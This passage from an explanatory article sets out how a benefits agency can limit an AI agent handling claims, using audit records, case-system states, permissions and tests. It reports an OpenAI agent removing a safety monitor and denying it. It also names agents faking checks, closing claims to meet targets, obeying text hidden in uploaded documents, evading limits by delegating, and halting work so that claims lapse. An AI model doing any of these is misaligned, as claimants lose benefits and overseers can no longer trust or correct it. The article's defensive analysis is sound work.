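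The table also needs a default for when a deadline passes and no person has acted: the claim stays open and any payment already running continues. Agencies may object that claims from people who have moved away or found work will pile up, but checking them should be manageable. If the agency sends 1,000 requests a week and 100 go unanswered, a caseworker who spends six minutes on each, phoning the claimant and looking for returned post, needs ten hours a week. She can then close the claims that are no longer valid, recording her name and a reason for each. The claimant should be able to appeal against a closure like any other refusal.

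#### What the agent must record

Darapaneni and colleagues want an auditable chain from the source data, through the recommendation and the decision, to the action and its effect. For a benefits office, the record should include:

- each action, with its time and the claim it affected
- the page that supports each fact in a summary
- whether the claimant stated a fact or the agent inferred it
- documents that the agent could not open or read
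- actions that the case system blocked
- who approved a step, and which documents that person had opened

Distinguishing statements from inferences would have helped Doyle. He had mentioned two unpaid afternoons in his brother's shop, and the software inferred "light work since the fall." OpenAI wants its models to make this distinction when they use information about a user, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

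Where possible, the case system should write this record, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

#### When it must hand over

The agent should pass a claim to a named caseworker when the claimant asks for a person, when evidence conflicts on a point that could change the result, or when it can't read a document. It should do the same if a message suggests that the claimant is ill, homeless or in distress.

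A routine step may also need a person to check it if one detail has changed. KIberblick describes an example from OpenAI's guidance in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details are different. In a benefits office, the detail might be an address. If Doyle has moved in with his brother since the last letter, the agent should have someone confirm his new address before sending him anything with a deadline.

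Deadlines should pause while a claim waits for the caseworker, because otherwise an agent that stops as a precaution can harm the claimant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public guidance on how its models should behave, required a timer after which an agent does nothing until someone confirms what it may do next. It also required models to default to inaction when two of the most basic rules conflict. Inaction is usually safe for an agent that edits files or books hotels, but if the agent stops on day 26 with Doyle's reply unread, and his claim lapses on day 28, he loses the benefit because the agent stopped.

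### Where to set the limit

Written instructions are the easiest place to start, and they can cover things that are hard to program, such as hinting that someone shouldn't bother to apply. They can also explain the purpose of a rule. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A capable model told that only people may end claims would probably treat marking a claim "withdrawn" as ending it, even if nobody had listed that status.

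But an agent can still break a written instruction. It may lose track of the instruction in a long file, or the instruction may conflict with another, such as one to clear 500 claims by Friday. The agent may also obey text that somebody has hidden in an uploaded document. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, such text has no authority by default, but the model still has to recognise it.

Tool permissions control which functions the agent can use. If it has no function for closing claims, it can't close one, however it interprets its instructions. Darapaneni and colleagues place the control at the tool call, when an agent asks another program to do something. They draw on a security standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which separates the component that decides whether to allow a request from the one that enforces the decision. The standard covers access to computer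 systems in general, so the agency still has to decide which requests to allow. OpenAI combines permissions with another safeguard for its personal agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. An agent that can send letters can tell Doyle that his claim has ended when it is still open, and he may believe it. The agent might also pass a task to another agent with wider permissions. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, an agent had to keep any sub-agents to the same limits. The October 2026 revision adds that a model should not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The agency can enforce this itself by denying every software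 account, not just this agent's, the power to close a claim.

A required output format restricts what the agent can give the caseworker. The agency could use a form with space for the evidence on each condition and a page number for each item, but no space for a recommendation. This would have kept the recommendation to refuse out of Doyle's summary, but the agent could still have entered "worked in a shop", with the correct page number, and left out "unpaid". A simple program can check that the words appear on page 14, but not whether something on page 15 changes their meaning.

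A limit is firmest when it is built into the case system, where every claim has a state such as "open", "awaiting documents" or "refused". The agency can set the system so that only a member of staff, logged in under their own name, can move a claim into a state that ends it or pauses payment. The limit then holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or an attacker takes control of it.

A role limit can still fail because of older software. For example, an old program might run every night and close any claim that has spent 14 days in "awaiting documents". The agent moves Doyle's claim into that state after a caseworker approves its letter, and two weeks later the old program closes the claim. The agent has kept to its role limit, and the old program has worked as usual. The agency therefore has to find every program that can end a claim, including those that nobody would call AI.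 It must also track waiting times separately, since a claim can stay "open" at the back of a queue for eleven months.

### What developers require of their customers

An agency that uses a commercial model usually has to accept the developer's usage policy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict high-stakes uses, but their restrictions differ in ways that matter for agents.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred customers from automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, replace "decisions" with "actions". The ban now covers submissions, transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services, in areas that include government services, medicine, insurance and migration. An agency could argue under the old wording that a document request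 was not a decision, but a request that can end a claim probably now needs human review.

The new wording isn't limited to unfavourable actions. Automatically approving a claim also affects someone's access to a benefit, so an agency that lets OpenAI's models approve claims on their own may be breaking the policy, unless it gets an exception, which OpenAI grants case by case.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* leaves more room for automatic grants, because it bars automated decisions only when they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and are made without human supervision. It names healthcare, insurance and social welfare among the high-risk areas. The policy refers to decisions, so it less clearly covers a document request. "Supervision" could also mean less than reviewing each case, such as a manager watching the daily totals.

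Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets separate requirements for high-risk uses in its *Usage Policy*. They include human oversight and telling people that AI is involved. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* clarified that these requirements apply when a model's output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. It gives legal, financial and employment-related uses as examples of high-risk uses. If the requirements extend to a benefits office, they would presumably cover a letter to Doyle but perhaps not a summary for his caseworker, although the summary did him more harm.

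OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent, *Using Operator in line with our policies*, use yet another term, barring automated decisions in sensitive areas such as migration without human "involvement". Its main policy doesn't define "review" either, so a customer could claim to comply even if a caseworker spends only ten seconds on each file. A claimant like Doyle is also not a party to these policies, which are terms between a developer and its customers.

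OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers how the model itself should behave. OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that, under a new section, models should support human oversight and correction and make their actions easy to follow.

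He also regrets that OpenAI has moved the duty to control side effects from the rules that no customer can override to a level where users can override it. This may make little difference to someone whose agent tidies their own inbox. In a benefits office, however, the agency gives the instructions, and Doyle is only the person in the file. The agency can switch off the protection in his case, so its own role limit has to protect him instead.

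The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight also applies to some of these agents. *AllotNet* notes that the Act's entry on public benefits covers a charity handling its own caseload only if the charity acts for a public authority, but *AllotNet* adopts the same duties voluntarily.

### Whether agents keep to their limits

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence. It leaves open whether organisations that deploy models should publish their own rules and evidence that the models follow them. A benefits agency has good reason to publish both, because claimants otherwise can't find out what its agent may do with their claims.

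One of GovAI's examples is OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, an older model, which includes tests of whether the model respects the ranking of its instructions. These tests are relevant to casework because an agent has to put its role limit above anything written in a claimant's documents. But a model could do well on them and still fail to mention that a document wouldn't open.

An omission like that matters in casework, because benefit claims often have missing pages and unreadable scans. Suppose Doyle's file contains twelve documents and his specialist's letter won't open. A summary of the other eleven may look complete, and his caseworker will have no reason to ask about the twelfth. The agency can instruct the agent to report such gaps. It can also have the case system compare the documents in the file with those the agent opened, a check that doesn't depend on the agent.

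An agency should also watch for shortcuts, such as an agent recording that it checked a payslip it never opened, or closing difficult claims to meet a target. One of OpenAI's own agents removed the safety monitor, but a single incident doesn't show how often a benefits agent would do anything similar. The agency therefore has to test its own role limit, and retest it whenever it changes the model.

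An office can test the agent on closed claims in a copy of the case system. If the agent handles 300 claims without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 1%, because the top of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For an office with 50,000 claims a year, that would allow up to 500 breaches a year. This is a good reason to have the case system block closures and to rely on the agent's compliance only for lesser matters.

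The agent may also behave better in a test than on live claims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tries to prevent this by requiring models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Customers can't override this rule. If models followed it perfectly, a test on closed claims would fairly indicate how they would behave on live ones. Since OpenAI admits that models don't yet follow the *Model Spec* fully, the agency should also keep checking samples of live claims.

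#### Several agents on one claim

An agency might have one agent read documents, another check the rules and a third write to claimants. This division could make errors harder to catch. The agent that writes to Doyle may rely on the year 2012 because two other agents have already handled it, even though neither compared it with his form.

Darapaneni and colleagues call a failure that spreads from one part of such a system to others a "cross-layer cascade", and they want the record to include an entry for every handoff between agents. With those entries, a caseworker could trace the wrong year back to the agent that misread it, but only after somebody noticed the mistake. The agency could also have one agent check each letter before it goes out, but that would help only if the agent read Doyle's form itself instead of relying on what the others passed on.

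Every agent also has to receive later changes. The 2025 *Model Spec* required sub-agents to respect such changes, including requests to stop work. If a caseworker tells one agent to stop working on Doyle's claim, the agent that writes the letters has to stop too.

#### Caseworkers who approve everything

The role limit also depends on the people who approve the agent's requests. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Caseworkers are probably susceptible too, given how often reviewers defer to software.

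The number of requests matters as much as the total time available. If a caseworker handles 40 claims a day and has two hours for approvals, an agent that asks six times per claim leaves her 30 seconds for each of 240 requests, which is little more than the time it takes to read one. If the agent asks only once per claim, she has 40 requests and three minutes for each, enough to open the file and see whether Doyle has already sent his bank statements. The sample role limit therefore lets the agent send reminders and extend deadlines without approval, and has it use one letter to request everything the claimant must supply.

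Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't show whether caseworkers are checking. The agency could again plant errors, such as a request for a document already in the file, and hold back any letter that a caseworker wrongly approves. If caseworkers approve most of the planted requests, the agency should move that action to the barred column, so that a caseworker has to open the file and write the letter herself.
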